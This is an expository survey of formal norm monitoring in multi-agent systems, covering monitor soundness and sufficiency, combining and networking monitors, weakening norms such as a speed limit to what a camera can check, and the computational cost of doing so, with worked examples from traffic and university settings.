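| Never above 60 mph | All comply | All violate | Every violation and every case of compliance |
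| Never above 70 mph | Some comply, some violate | All violate | Violations above 70 mph only |
| Never above 50 mph | All comply | Some comply, some violate | Compliance by slow drivers, but no violations |
| Driver always wears a seat belt | Some comply, some violate | Some comply, some violate | Nothing |

All four monitors are sound, including the last, which never reports a false violation because it never reports any. Soundness alone is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is useful.

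The paper's bottleneck example is less obvious. The test is "always, if the left-hand car is past the bottleneck, so is the right-hand car". A run can fail only if the left-hand car gets past while the right-hand car is still on the bottleneck or in front of it. The left-hand car must then have taken the other's priority or shared the bottleneck with it, so every failing run violates the norm. But a dangerous run in which both cars enter and leave the bottleneck together passes, as does a run in which the right-hand car crosses first. The monitor cannot tell these two runs apart, so it cannot report the dangerous one.

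The phrase "on that system" in the theorem matters because two formulas that differ in general can still agree on every run a system allows. Suppose someone reprograms the robot so that after a first trip to the permitted room it can only go back there. "Next, $p$" and "always, $p$" then hold in exactly the same runs, so a monitor that observes one trip is enough to check a norm about all of them. Knowing what agents can do can therefore replace some observation.

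A sufficient monitor always exists in principle, since one can choose the norm itself as the test, but it may not be possible to build. Bulling and colleagues point out that a complicated norm will probably need a complicated test, so they combine several simple monitors.

### What the model leaves out

The model classifies complete, infinite runs, while an actual monitor has to reach its verdicts partway through. Bollig's work on finite histories shows how much this can matter. In each of his four small systems, an observer sees a normal signal at every step unless an error occurs. The error itself is invisible, but it may have visible effects:

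- In the first system, a warning signal appears two steps after the error and stays on. The observer knows about the error at that point.
- In the second, the signal remains normal forever. The observer never finds out.
- In the third, the normal signal is absent at the moment of the error, so the observer knows at once.
- In the fourth, the warning signal is certain to appear eventually, but the delay has no upper limit.

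If the error is a norm violation, an observer of the first, third or fourth system is a sufficient monitor under Bulling and colleagues' definitions, because the whole run always reveals the error. The definitions do not distinguish an immediate verdict from one that could take any length of time, a difference that would matter to a company that wants compensation before its contract expires.

The second system corresponds to a missed violation in the 2013 model. Bollig also considers cases where this situation is desirable, and calls a system opaque if an observer can never be certain that a secret event took place, such as somebody opening a confidential file. An agent hiding a violation would want the system to be opaque to the monitor.

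Another limit is that the model takes the set $R$ of possible runs as given. Cimatti and colleagues state this input as an explicit assumption about the system and show how much it can contribute. In one of their examples, a property requires event $a$ to occur within the first 10 units of time and event $b$ not to occur within the first 20. For instance, $a$ could be servicing a machine and $b$ the machine overheating. The monitor observes each $a$, sometimes with an uncertain timestamp, but cannot observe $b$ at all.

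Suppose the machine is serviced ($a$) at time 0, again between times 6 and 7, and again between times 15 and 16. Without further information the verdict is undecided, because the monitor has no sensor for overheating ($b$) and the machine might have overheated unobserved. Cimatti and colleagues add the assumption that $b$ never occurs within 10 time units of an $a$. The first service then rules out overheating until time 10, the second until at least time 16 and the third until at least time 25. By time 16 the monitor can declare the property satisfied.

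If the assumption is false, the verdict can be false too. The machine might overheat at time 12 because a mechanic did the second service badly. The monitor's observations would be the same, so it would still report that the property is satisfied. It would not return the "out-of-model" verdict, which applies only when the observations contradict the assumption. The soundness proof also relies on the assumption, because the actual run can be among the monitor's possible runs only if the designer included it in $R$.

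Bulling and colleagues leave finite runs, incorrect monitors and costs for future work. They define incorrect monitors but do not analyse how often one would be wrong, which would require probabilities. They also do not consider the cost of observation, so the model cannot show whether a more discriminating monitor would be worth the cost. The model assigns violations to runs, not to agents. If both cars are on the bottleneck at once, the monitor can establish that somebody broke the rule against sharing it, but not which driver to fine.

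In the closest successor to the 2013 paper, with which it shares an author, Alechina and colleagues accept that more observation cannot resolve some undecided verdicts. They argue that improving a monitor may be too expensive or even impossible, so they change the norm to suit the monitor instead.

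## Combining monitors to detect every violation

A monitor that leaves a violation undecided may need only a second source of evidence. If one camera records when the left-hand car enters the bottleneck and another records where the right-hand car is, the two recordings together can settle a question that neither settles alone. Bulling and colleagues model this by keeping only the runs that every monitor considers possible. When a run $r$ happens, two monitors $m_1$ and $m_2$ leave the sets $m_1(r)$ and $m_2(r)$, and their combination leaves the overlap:

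$$(m_1 \oplus m_2)(r) = m_1(r) \cap m_2(r).$$

A designer can add further monitors in the same way, and the order makes no difference.

### Two monitors that establish nothing alone

Suppose a plant has a red pump and a silver pump, and the norm requires exactly one to be on after start-up. (The paper uses two abstract facts, *r* and *s*, instead of pumps.) After its first step the system stays in the same state forever, so there are only four runs. One monitor registers whether the red pump is on, and the other whether the silver pump is on.

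| Pumps running | Norm | Red monitor leaves | Silver monitor leaves | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Violates | Both, red only | Both, silver only | Both |
| Red only | Complies | Both, red only | Red only, neither | Red only |
| Silver only | Complies | Silver only, neither | Both, silver only | Silver only |
| Neither | Violates | Silver only, neither | Red only, neither | Neither |

On their own, the red and silver monitors are each undecided in every case, because the plant complies only if exactly one pump is running and each monitor observes only its own pump. Together they always identify the run that actually happened, so their combination is ideal.

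The monitors have to pool their observations before anyone applies the norm. Pooling their verdicts would not help here, because both monitors always return "undecided".

A single monitor testing the statement "both pumps are running" cannot replace the pair of monitors. It has only two classes, one containing the run with both pumps on and the other containing the remaining three runs. It detects the violation when both pumps are running but misses the violation when neither is, because it cannot distinguish that run from the two compliant ones. The pair tests each pump separately, whereas a negative result from the single monitor does not show which pumps are off.

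A single monitor that tested "exactly one pump is running" would be sufficient, since its test is the norm itself, but it could not establish which pump was on. Testing a single formula sorts runs into at most two classes, so it cannot separate all four runs as combined monitors can.

### When a combination is sufficient

Combining $n$ tests gives every run a pattern of $n$ results, such as "pass, fail, fail". Runs with the same pattern are indistinguishable, so the combination has at most $2^n$ classes, which is 4 for two tests and 1,024 for ten. The actual number may be smaller. For example, the tests "never above 60 mph" and "never above 70 mph" produce three classes instead of four, because a car that passes the first cannot fail the second. A test that always gives the same result as an existing one, or always the opposite result, adds no classes.

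Bulling and colleagues prove that a combination of such tests is always correct and consistent, which also makes it sound. Adding a test can resolve an undecided verdict by splitting a class that mixes compliant and violating runs, but it cannot change a definite verdict. If every run in a class violates the norm, so does every run in any part of that class.

Their Theorem 2 states that a combination of monitors is sufficient to detect every violation if and only if, for every pattern of answers, either all the runs with that pattern violate the norm or none of them does. The designer could then list alarm patterns that cover every violating run and no compliant one. For the pumps, the alarm patterns are "both on" and "both off". With only one test, there are two patterns, and the theorem reduces to the earlier result about single-formula monitors.

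The placement of the boundaries between classes matters more than the number of classes. Two classes are enough to detect every violation if they match the norm, but a combination with a thousand classes misses violations if even one class is mixed.

### Three monitors at the bottleneck

In the main example, three monitors watch for breaches of the priority rule and the rule against sharing the bottleneck. Each monitor tests a statement about what the right-hand car does whenever the left-hand car moves onto the bottleneck:

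- **Stays in front:** the right-hand car is in front of the bottleneck both before and after the move.
- **Stays on:** the right-hand car is on the bottleneck both before and after the move.
- **Drives on:** the right-hand car is in front of the bottleneck before the move and on it afterwards.

Each statement describes one way of breaking the norm, so a pass is usually bad news.

These are the only ways to break it. The left-hand car breaks the priority rule if it enters the bottleneck while both cars are in front, whether or not the right-hand car enters at the same moment. It breaks the rule against sharing if it joins a right-hand car that stays on the bottleneck. The right-hand car could also join a left-hand car that is already there, but then the left-hand car has already broken the priority rule by entering while the other was still in front.

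Bulling and colleagues briefly argue that the three monitors together are sufficient. They do not list the classes, but applying their definitions to each case gives the following table.

| Right-hand car as the left-hand car enters | Norm | "Stays in front" | "Stays on" | "Drives on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in front of the bottleneck | Violates | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Stays on the bottleneck | Violates | Fail | Pass | Fail |
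| Drives onto the bottleneck | Violates | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Leaves the bottleneck | Complies | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Is already past the bottleneck | Complies | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Anything, because the left-hand car never enters | Complies | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last row exists only if the left-hand car may wait forever. The paper allows cars to wait and mentions no limit. A car that never enters passes all three tests because any statement about what happens whenever it enters is then trivially true.

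If cars can wait forever, each monitor alone is undecided on every run. For example, the runs that pass the "stays in front" monitor include both priority violations and the harmless run in which the left-hand car never moves, and the runs that fail also include both violations and harmless runs. Bulling and colleagues write that this monitor detects the violations it tests for, but under their definition of detection, that is true only if the left-hand car must eventually enter.

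With the "stays on" monitor added, a run that passes exactly one of the two tests must be a violation. Compliant runs pass both tests if the left-hand car never enters, and fail both if it enters in either of the two compliant ways. The pair still misses the violation in which the right-hand car drives on at the same moment, because that run also fails both tests. Each of the other pairs likewise misses the violation that its missing monitor tests for.

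With all three monitors, only five of the eight possible patterns of test results occur. A run violates the norm if it passes exactly one test and complies if it passes none or all of them. No class contains both violating and compliant runs, so the combination is a perfect monitor for this norm. It is not ideal because, for example, it cannot detect how long a car waited before entering.

It can also report a violation quickly. The left-hand car cannot reverse, so it enters at most once, and the results of all three tests are final as soon as it does.

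A designer could manage with two monitors by testing for the compliant ways of entering instead. One would test whether the right-hand car leaves the bottleneck as the left-hand car enters, and the other whether the right-hand car is already past it. A run violates the norm exactly when it fails both tests. Neither test is enough alone, because each also fails runs that comply in the other way. The number of monitors a norm requires therefore depends on both the number of ways to break it and the tests the designer can use.

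### Checking a combination before installing it

A table is enough for two cars and three monitors, but larger systems need an algorithm. A sufficient monitor always exists, since a test of the norm itself qualifies, so a designer needs to start from the monitors that are available. Bulling and colleagues consider whether a given monitor is sufficient, whether a given combination is, and whether some selection from a list would form a sufficient combination.

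They prove that all of these problems are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

The check searches for a counterexample, a pattern of answers shared by a violating run and a compliant one. It finds the two runs using model checking, a standard technique for determining whether every run of a system satisfies a formula. The algorithm can examine one pattern at a time, so it never has to store all $2^n$ of them.

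The problem remains hard even with simple monitors, because the difficulty comes from the system and the norm. A camera with its lens cap on, for example, is sufficient only if every run complies with the norm or every run violates it, and determining whether every run complies is itself a model-checking problem.

Combining monitors does not put the problem in a harder complexity class than ordinary model checking, so designers can use existing methods to solve it before buying any cameras. The worst case is still a serious obstacle, partly because the model can become enormous. Two cars with three positions each give nine states, but ten such cars would give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

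To find out whether any selection of monitors from a list is sufficient, the designer only needs to check the whole list combined, because adding a monitor never makes a combination worse. If the whole list is insufficient, the designer has to find a new kind of monitor or change the norm.

If the answer is yes, the designer will probably want to leave some monitors out. One method is to remove them one at a time, checking after each removal that the rest are still sufficient. This can leave more monitors than necessary. Suppose the list contains all five bottleneck monitors described above. If the designer first removes the two that test for compliant entries, none of the remaining three can be removed. Removing those three first would have left only two. The results also do not identify the cheapest selection, because the model leaves out costs.

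### The effect of one incorrect monitor

Extra monitors can only help as long as all of them are correct. Suppose that $m_1$ wrongly rules out the actual run, so that $r \notin m_1(r)$. A run belongs to the overlap only if it belongs to every set, which means that

$$r \notin m_1(r) \cap m_2(r) \cap \dots \cap m_k(r),$$

whatever the other monitors observe. Adding more of them cannot restore the missing run.

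Combining monitors can even make the damage worse. Suppose the red pump's sensor is stuck and always registers the pump as running, while the silver pump's sensor works.

| Pumps actually running | Red monitor leaves | Silver monitor leaves | Overlap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver only | Both, red only | Both, silver only | Both | False alarm |
| Neither | Both, red only | Red only, neither | Red only | Violation declared compliant |

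Used alone, the faulty monitor would be undecided in both cases, so nobody would be wrongly fined or cleared. Adding the accurate reading from the silver pump turns the error into a definite but wrong verdict. The combined monitor is no longer sound, even though one of its two sources works perfectly.

A third monitor can reveal the fault but not correct it. Suppose it tests whether exactly one pump is running. When only the silver pump is on, the three readings are "red on", "silver on" and "exactly one on". No state fits all three, so the overlap is empty. The designer then knows that a monitor is faulty but not which one, because any two of the readings are consistent. Bulling and colleagues suggest using their framework to detect faulty monitors but do not work out how. Combining readings that may be wrong requires a method in which not every monitor can rule out a possibility by itself.

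### Sharing observations across a network

Even if every monitor is correct, something has to combine their observations. A central computer can do this, but monitoring stops if it fails. *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing* (Testerink, Dastani and Meyer, 2014) describes a network of monitors that pass their observations to one another instead.

Each monitor observes certain facts directly and is responsible for a set of norms, which may depend on facts that only other monitors can observe. At each time step, the monitors forward what they have observed or received to their neighbours, and a message takes one step to cross each link. A monitor therefore learns a fact after as many steps as there are links between it and the nearest monitor that observes the fact, and the delay is infinite if no path connects them. Once messages have arrived, the monitor eliminates the histories they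 rule out and reports a violation if every remaining history contains one.

The paper's example is a motorway with a priority lane for vehicles such as buses and taxis with permits. A car in this lane must leave it or obtain a permit before traffic becomes dense. Three monitors are arranged in a line. The first observes whether the car is in the lane, the second observes the traffic, and the third observes whether the car has a permit. The second monitor is responsible for the norm and receives the other two monitors' observations one step late.

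| Step | What happens | What the traffic monitor learns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car is on the lane without a permit in light traffic | Traffic is light | Undecided |
| 1 | Traffic becomes dense, and the car is still there without a permit | Traffic is dense, and at step 0 the car was on the lane without a permit | Undecided |
| 2 | The driver obtains a permit | At step 1 the car was still on the lane without a permit | Violation |

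The driver breaks the norm at step 1, but the traffic monitor cannot detect the violation until step 2. If the lane monitor were assigned the norm instead, it would detect the violation at step 3, because information about the permit would have to cross two links. A designer can therefore speed up detection without installing anything, by assigning the norm to a better-placed monitor.

The example also shows why the timing of observations matters. Testerink and colleagues assume that the monitors work in perfect synchrony, so the traffic monitor can match each message to the step it describes. If the clocks drifted, the monitor might pair the permit from step 2 with the traffic at step 1 and clear the driver. They acknowledge that distributed systems cannot always guarantee synchrony.

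Testerink and colleagues prove two main results about delay, although they give only sketches of the proofs:

- If every fact in a norm reaches the responsible monitor with a finite delay, that monitor eventually detects every violation. If all the delays are zero, it detects each violation immediately.
- If a network detects a violation at all, it does so within as many steps as it has monitors. The slowest arrangement is a single line.

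The second result limits how long detection takes but does not guarantee that it happens, since a violation can go undetected forever if the monitors cannot obtain a crucial fact. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how quickly real networks detect violations or how much traffic they generate. Its algorithm may also scale poorly, because the number of possible states each monitor has to track often grows exponentially with the number of facts.

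Monitors do not always need to share observations. If nobody may enter a building without a badge, and one camera watches the front door and another the back, each camera misses every intruder who uses the other door. Together they miss nobody, and a guard only needs to respond when either raises an alarm. Testerink and colleagues make this point with an abstract example that does not quite work, because the norm is broken in every possible state. By their definition, either monitor would therefore detect the violation without observing anything. Adding a state in which nobody enters fixes the example.

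### What the monitors should send

The pumps require monitors to share more information than the doors do. A verdict from each monitor is enough for the doors, but verdicts are useless for the pumps, so the monitors must share their observations. *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017) compares the observation-sharing network with two alternatives.

In one alternative, which Testerink takes from Bauer and Falcone, the monitors send each other rewritten versions of the norm. Suppose a norm requires a valve to be open now and a pump to start at some point. A monitor that observes only the valve confirms the first part and passes on a shorter formula for what remains to be checked. In the other alternative, each monitor combines the answers it receives with its own and sends a single answer: true, false or unknown. The table gives Testerink's figures for a network of ten monitors.

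| What monitors send | Connections required | Longest delay in steps | Most messages per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten norms | Every monitor to every other | 10 | 10 |
| Single answers | One-way links without loops | 0 | 45 |
| Observations | Any network | 10 | 90 |

The delay is zero only because Testerink assumes that answers cross the network instantly. The number of messages is an incomplete measure of traffic, because an answer is always short but a rewritten norm can keep growing if it mentions a fact that no monitor can observe.

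Sending single answers limits which norms the monitors can check jointly. Suppose one monitor confirms that a car was on the priority lane at some point and another confirms that traffic was dense at some point. The two answers do not establish that both were true at the same time. Testerink therefore finds that monitors exchanging such answers cannot divide a norm with a deadline between them, so one monitor has to observe everything the norm depends on. The monitors can still divide the work by checking different norms.

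The same limit applies to combinations of single-formula tests, because each test gives only one result for a whole run. Whether the overlap is small enough to settle a question depends on how much each monitor records. Recording the car's position at every step rules out far more runs than recording only whether the car ever used the lane.

Sending less does have a privacy advantage. Suppose the statement "the car is at this location and there is a traffic jam there" is false. Someone who intercepts the answer cannot tell whether the car was elsewhere or the road was clear. Intercepting the separate observations would reveal the car's location.

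### Failed monitors and lost messages

Testerink also studies what happens when monitors fail. He calls a network $k$-robust if it can lose any $k$ of its supporting monitors, rearrange its connections and still check the same norms. In one example, two monitors at different locations detect whether a car is caught in a traffic jam, and only one has a backup. The network is not robust against even one failure, because if the monitor without a backup fails, its location is no longer monitored.

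This analysis assumes that a monitor either works correctly or is unavailable, and never sends false information. The assumption matters because false information can rule out the actual run, and a backup monitor does not restore that run. Losing a correct monitor only leaves more runs possible, so the network may miss violations but raises no false alarms.

A missing message can have the same effect as a false one. In the 2014 algorithm, monitors report a fact only when it holds, and the receiver, like the aerospace prototype, treats silence as proof that the fact did not hold. A lost report of a permit can therefore cause a false alarm, and a lost report that a car was on the priority lane can hide a violation.

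Monitors could avoid these mistakes by also reporting when a fact does not hold. If no report arrived, the receiver would then know that it lacked information and leave the verdict undecided, but the monitors would have to send many more messages.

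## Weakening a norm to what a speed camera can check

If no combination of the available monitors detects every violation, the designer can keep the monitors and change the norm. Alechina and colleagues give a method that takes the designer's ideal norm and a list of the conditions that the monitor can test, and produces a replacement norm that the monitor can check perfectly. Because the replacement is weaker, the monitor misses some violations of the ideal norm, but it never reports an agent who complied with the ideal norm.

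The main example is a speed limit of 60 mph on a stretch of ring road. The camera there can detect whether a car is exceeding 70 mph, but it cannot distinguish 60 mph from 70 mph.

### Norms with a condition and a deadline

The method applies to conditional norms, which have three main parts: a condition $c$ that brings the norm into force, a fact $f$ that the norm requires or forbids, and a deadline $d$. Each is a statement that is true or false in any given state. Once $c$ has held, the obligation $(c, O(f), d)$ requires the agent to bring about $f$ by the time $d$ holds, and the prohibition $(c, P(f), d)$ requires the agent to avoid $f$ until $d$ holds. The deadline can be any event, such as a car reaching the end of a stretch of road.

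In the example, a car passes positions 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and its speed at position 2 is 60, 70 or 80 mph. The speed limit can take either form:

- **Prohibition:** after position 1, the car must not be at position 2 doing 70 or 80 before it reaches position 3.
- **Obligation:** after position 1, the car must pass position 2 at 60 before it reaches position 3.

To check an obligation, the monitor goes through the run one state at a time, using a flag to keep track of whether the norm is in force. In each state, it takes these steps:

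1. If $c$ holds, it switches the flag on.
2. If the flag is on and $d$ holds but $f$ does not, it reports a violation and stops.
3. If the flag is on and $f$ holds, it switches the flag off, because the agent has fulfilled the obligation.

For a prohibition, the monitor reports a violation in step 2 if $f$ holds but $d$ does not. In step 3, it switches the flag off if $d$ holds, because the prohibition has expired. The two forms produce the same result for a car that does 70, but at different times.

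| State of the car | Prohibition | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Comes into force | Comes into force |
| Position 2 at 70 mph | Violated | Still open |
| Position 3 | Already reported | Violated |

If $f$ and $d$ first hold in the same state, the obligation counts as fulfilled and the prohibition as expired, so neither is violated. If the run ends before the deadline, the monitor reports no violation, although the agent could still commit one later.

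The check needs only the current state and the flag, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the run. However, conditional norms can express less than temporal logic can. Repeating a state never changes the result of the check, so a conditional norm cannot ban cars from spending two steps in a row on the bottleneck unless the state includes a step counter.

### Queries that group states and runs

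The check works only if the monitor can determine whether $c$, $f$ and $d$ hold. Alechina and colleagues therefore describe a monitor by its queries, the yes-or-no questions it can answer about a state. A query might be "Is the object ahead a car?" or "Is anybody in the driving seat?" The ring-road camera has four queries.

| State of the car | At position 1? | At position 2? | At position 3? | Doing 60 or 70? |
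|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Position 2 at 60 mph | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Position 2 at 70 mph | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Position 2 at 80 mph | No | Yes | No | No |
| Position 3 | No | No | Yes | No |

(The model gives the car a speed only at position 2, so the answer to the last query is "no" elsewhere.)

States with the same query answers belong to the same type. Four queries allow up to $2^4 = 16$ types, but only four occur here, partly because a car cannot be in two positions at once. The second and third rows are identical, so the camera cannot distinguish those two states.

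Two runs are indistinguishable if their states match in type at every step. Bulling and colleagues group whole infinite runs, whereas here the grouping of states determines the grouping of finite runs. The same unanimity rule applies, so the monitor reaches a definite verdict only if it holds for all indistinguishable runs. The camera detects a violation when a car does 80, but it cannot distinguish 60 from 70, so the verdict at those speeds is undecided. If a car goes round the ring road twice without doing 80, four combinations of speeds are possible. Three of them break the limit, but the verdict is still undecided because the car might have done 60 both times.

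If the queries can express $c$, $f$ and $d$ exactly, the monitor is perfect for the norm. Adding queries or monitors can shrink the set of undecided runs but never enlarge it.

Alechina and colleagues state this last result, their Proposition 2, as an equivalence, but the converse is false. A monitor can lack some of another monitor's queries even if every run it leaves undecided is also undecided for the other. Suppose one camera can answer "is the car doing 60?" and another "is the car doing 70 or 80?", and both can identify the car's position. Each is perfect for the speed limit, so neither leaves any run undecided, yet neither has the other's speed query.

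### Inner and outer approximation

When the queries cannot express part of a norm, the method replaces that part with a statement that they can express. There are two ways to do this. The inner approximation $f^-$ is true only when the monitor's answers guarantee $f$. The outer approximation $f^+$ is true whenever the answers leave $f$ possible. If $\theta$ stands for a type, then

$$f^- = \text{the disjunction of every } \theta \text{ in which } f \text{ always holds},$$

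$$f^+ = \text{the disjunction of every } \theta \text{ in which } f \text{ can hold}.$$

A disjunction joins statements with "or". Therefore, $f^-$ implies $f$, and $f$ implies $f^+$. If the queries can express $f$ exactly, all three are equivalent.

What can hold within a type depends on background knowledge, which the designer supplies as a list of axioms, for example, that a car has only one speed at a time.

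The recipe for weakening a norm is:

- $(c, O(f), d)$ becomes $(c^-, O(f^+), d^-)$.
- $(c, P(f), d)$ becomes $(c^-, P(f^-), d^+)$.

Each replacement makes the norm harder to violate. Obligations and prohibitions both come into force only when the monitor is certain that the condition holds. An obligation becomes easier to fulfil and its deadline may come later, while a prohibition covers fewer states and may expire sooner.

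Weakening a norm can move the deadline later for an obligation but earlier for a prohibition. Suppose a deadline falls at noon on Friday, but the monitor can query only the date, so it cannot determine during Friday whether noon has passed. If lecturers have to return feedback by the deadline, the weakened obligation gives them until the end of Friday. If students must not discuss an exam before the deadline, the weakened prohibition ends as soon as Friday begins. The monitor therefore misses violations when feedback arrives on Friday afternoon or students discuss the exam on Friday morning.

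No run that complies with the original norm can violate the weakened one. For an obligation, suppose that a run violates $(c^-, O(f^+), d^-)$. Then $c^-$ held in some state, $d^-$ held in that state or a later one, and $f^+$ was false from the first of these states to the second. Three implications give the result:

1. Since $c^-$ implies $c$, the original obligation was in force.
2. Since $f$ implies $f^+$, and $f^+$ was false throughout, the agent did not bring about $f$ during that time.
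3. Since $d^-$ implies $d$, the original deadline had arrived.

The run therefore violates the original obligation too, possibly at an earlier state, because $d$ can become true before $d^-$ does. Similarly, for a prohibition, if $c^-$ held, $f^-$ held then or later, and $d^+$ was false throughout, then the original prohibition was in force when $f$ occurred.

The guarantee depends on accurate answers and true axioms. If proper feedback always contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, the university's program can check for both as an outer approximation of "the feedback is proper". A lecturer who sends proper feedback as an audio recording would break this assumption and receive an undeserved reminder.

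### What the weakened speed limit catches

The camera can query all three positions, so the condition and deadline of the speed limit stay the same and only the part about speed has to change.

The original norm forbids driving at 70 or 80 at position 2. The camera can identify cars doing 80 there, but it can't distinguish cars doing 70 from cars doing 60, which comply. The inner approximation includes only types in which every car violates the norm, so the weakened norm forbids only 80 at position 2.

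The obligation form gives the same result. Its outer approximation of "position 2 at 60" should be the type "position 2, doing 60 or 70", so a car can fulfil the weakened obligation at either speed. The paper prints the other type, "position 2, not doing 60 or 70". This must be a slip, because an outer approximation has to be true whenever the original statement is, and the printed type excludes a car at 60. A monitor built from the printed version would report every car doing 60 or 70 and clear those doing 80.

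Under the weakened limit, the camera catches only the cars doing 80, which it could already detect under the original limit. The same is true of the method in general. If a run violates the weakened norm, every run the monitor cannot distinguish from it violates the original norm, so the unanimity rule would already have returned a verdict of violation.

Weakening the norm lets the designer know exactly which norm the monitor can enforce, and the monitor can apply the simple check without comparing runs. However, a driver doing 70 is now judged compliant instead of "undecided", so nobody has a reason to investigate unless the designer also keeps the original verdict.

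### A stricter norm that misses nothing

A designer who cares more about missed violations than false alarms could strengthen the norm instead. Alechina and colleagues do not work out this option, but it follows from reversing each of their approximations. An obligation becomes $(c^+, O(f^-), d^+)$ and a prohibition becomes $(c^+, P(f^+), d^-)$. By the same reasoning as before, any run that violates the original norm also violates the stricter one.

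The result is useless for the speed limit because the monitor reports every car that completes the stretch, whether the norm is a prohibition or an obligation. The outer approximation of "position 2 at 70 or 80" must include the type that contains cars doing 70, which also contains cars doing 60. The stricter prohibition therefore forbids being at position 2 at any speed. The obligation is impossible to meet because no output from the camera guarantees that a car is doing 60.

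Suppose that 1,000 drivers pass the camera, with the following speeds.

| Speed at position 2 | Drivers | Actual limit of 60 | Weakened norm | Stricter norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 900 | Complies | Confirmed compliance | False alarm |
| 70 mph | 80 | Violates | Missed violation | Detected violation |
| 80 mph | 20 | Violates | Detected violation | Detected violation |

The weakened norm catches 20 of the 100 offenders and punishes nobody else. The stricter norm catches all 100 but also punishes 900 innocent drivers. Judged by these errors alone, the stricter norm is preferable only if missing one offender is more than $900/80 = 11.25$ times as bad as punishing one innocent driver.

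Even this comparison makes the stricter norm look better than it is, because it treats detection as valuable in itself. If drivers pay the same fine at every speed, the fine gives them no reason to slow down and works like a toll.

A stricter norm makes more sense when the response to a reported violation is mild. Under a stricter obligation, every lecturer at the university would receive a reminder, which might be acceptable if late or poor feedback does serious harm to students. A report could also trigger a closer inspection instead of a penalty.

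### The best approximation and the effort of finding it

A norm that nobody can break never causes false alarms, but it also misses every violation. Alechina and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that the recipe avoids false alarms without missing more violations than it has to. The recipe's norm detects every violation detected by any other norm that uses only the monitor's queries and never counts a compliant run as a violation.

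In the camera example, a rival norm that catches a car doing 70 would have to forbid a type that also contains cars doing 60, so it would punish a compliant driver. The general proof shows that any rival norm that detects an extra violation must also count a compliant run as a violation in some possible system.

The words "some possible system" matter because the theorem compares norms across every system that fits the designer's axioms. In a particular system, a coincidence might allow a better approximation. Suppose every car currently passes a toll booth just before position 1, and the monitor can query the booth but not position 1. The designer could then replace being at position 1 with passing the booth as the norm's condition. If someone later opened a slip road between the booth and position 1, drivers who joined there would escape the norm. Alechina and colleagues exclude such approximations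 because a small change to the environment can break them.

Even the best approximation may be poor. If a sensor can detect heavy vehicles but cannot distinguish lorries from buses, the best approximation of a ban on lorries forbids nothing.

The theorem also does not help the designer choose between monitors. Alechina and colleagues mention choosing between a few accurate speed cameras and many cheaper, less accurate ones. The accurate cameras would miss a car that does 80 where there is no camera, while the cheaper ones would miss a car that does 70 anywhere. Neither option catches everything the other does, so the designer has to estimate how common and how dangerous each violation is.

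Finding the best approximation can also take a lot of computation, because the method examines every possible type, and 20 queries allow more than a million types. The designer only has to do this once, before monitoring begins, but the resulting norm may be too long to use.

Theorem 4 indicates that no cleverer method will avoid this problem in every case, because approximating norms is at least as hard as interpolation, a standard problem in logic. In interpolation, we are given two statements, $A$ and $B$, where $A$ implies $B$, and must find a statement that $A$ implies, that implies $B$, and that mentions only facts appearing in both $A$ and $B$. For example, "the car is red and doing 80" implies "the car is doing 80 or has no driver", and "the car is doing 80" lies between them.

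A method for approximating norms would also solve this problem. Suppose the monitor's queries are the facts that $A$ and $B$ share, and let $A^+$ be the outer approximation that the method computes for an obligation to bring about $A$. By definition, $A$ implies $A^+$, and $A^+$ implies every other consequence of $A$ that the queries can express. A theorem by the logician William Craig guarantees that at least one such consequence implies $B$, so $A^+$ also implies $B$ and is a solution.

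Alechina and colleagues conclude that, for practical purposes, approximation requires exponential time in the worst case, because some intermediate statements are exponentially long. This conclusion depends on an assumption about circuit size that cryptographers commonly make but nobody has proved. Proving the assumption would also settle whether P equals NP (*The Size of Interpolants in Modal Logics*, 2025).

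When the queries are basic facts, the outer approximation $A^+$ is a uniform interpolant, because it works for every $B$ that shares only those facts with $A$. The same paper also shows that uniform interpolants always have a compact form if and only if polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in NP, which researchers consider unlikely.

Some cases are easy even though the problem is hard in the worst case. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter, 2025) presents four ways to compute interpolants, including quantifier elimination. In this method, the designer removes a fact that the monitor cannot query by writing the statement once with the fact true and once with it false, then joining the two versions with "or". If the monitor cannot detect rain, "the lane is closed and it is raining" reduces to "the lane is closed". Each removal can double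 the length of the statement, so the method is quick for a few hidden facts but may be impractical for many.

### Drivers who know the real limit

Alechina and colleagues give two reasons why weakened norms matter. Agents that take norms into account can decide rationally whether to comply only if they know which norms are actually in force. The designer also needs to know whether the norm the monitor can enforce is close enough to the ideal one.

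The only reason to publish the weakened norm is to meet the agents' needs, and publishing it is risky. A driver who cares only about fines and travel time will learn that driving at 70 brings no fine. If all 1,000 drivers in the earlier example switched to 70, violations would rise from 100 to 1,000, while reported violations would fall from 20 to zero. Theorem 3 does not rule this out, because it compares norms by which runs they count as violations, not by how often agents choose each run.

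Evidence from Finland suggests that drivers respond to the limit that cameras enforce, although many do not drive right up to it. Luoma, Rajamäki and Malmivuo (2012), in *Effects of reduced threshold of automated speed enforcement on speed and safety*, studied a rural road where a publicly announced change lowered the cameras' threshold from 20 km/h to 4 km/h above the limit. They compared speeds before and after the change, using another road as a control. The mean speed fell by 2.5 km/h, and the proportion of vehicles above the limit fell by 11.8 percentage points.

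Kallberg (2010), in *What can Estonia learn from the Finnish Experience*, reports that lowering the threshold roughly halved the proportion of speeding vehicles, which implies that about a quarter of vehicles were speeding beforehand. The other three-quarters kept to the limit even though the cameras had a tolerance of 20 km/h. Kallberg also reports that the number of offences processed did not increase, despite the much lower threshold.

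The Finnish experiment only partly tests the objection. A publicity campaign accompanied the new threshold and may have caused some of the effect. The experiment also made enforcement stricter, and announcing a more lenient threshold might have a different effect. Software agents could be less restrained than Finnish drivers, since a program designed to minimise travel time without incurring fines would always choose 70.

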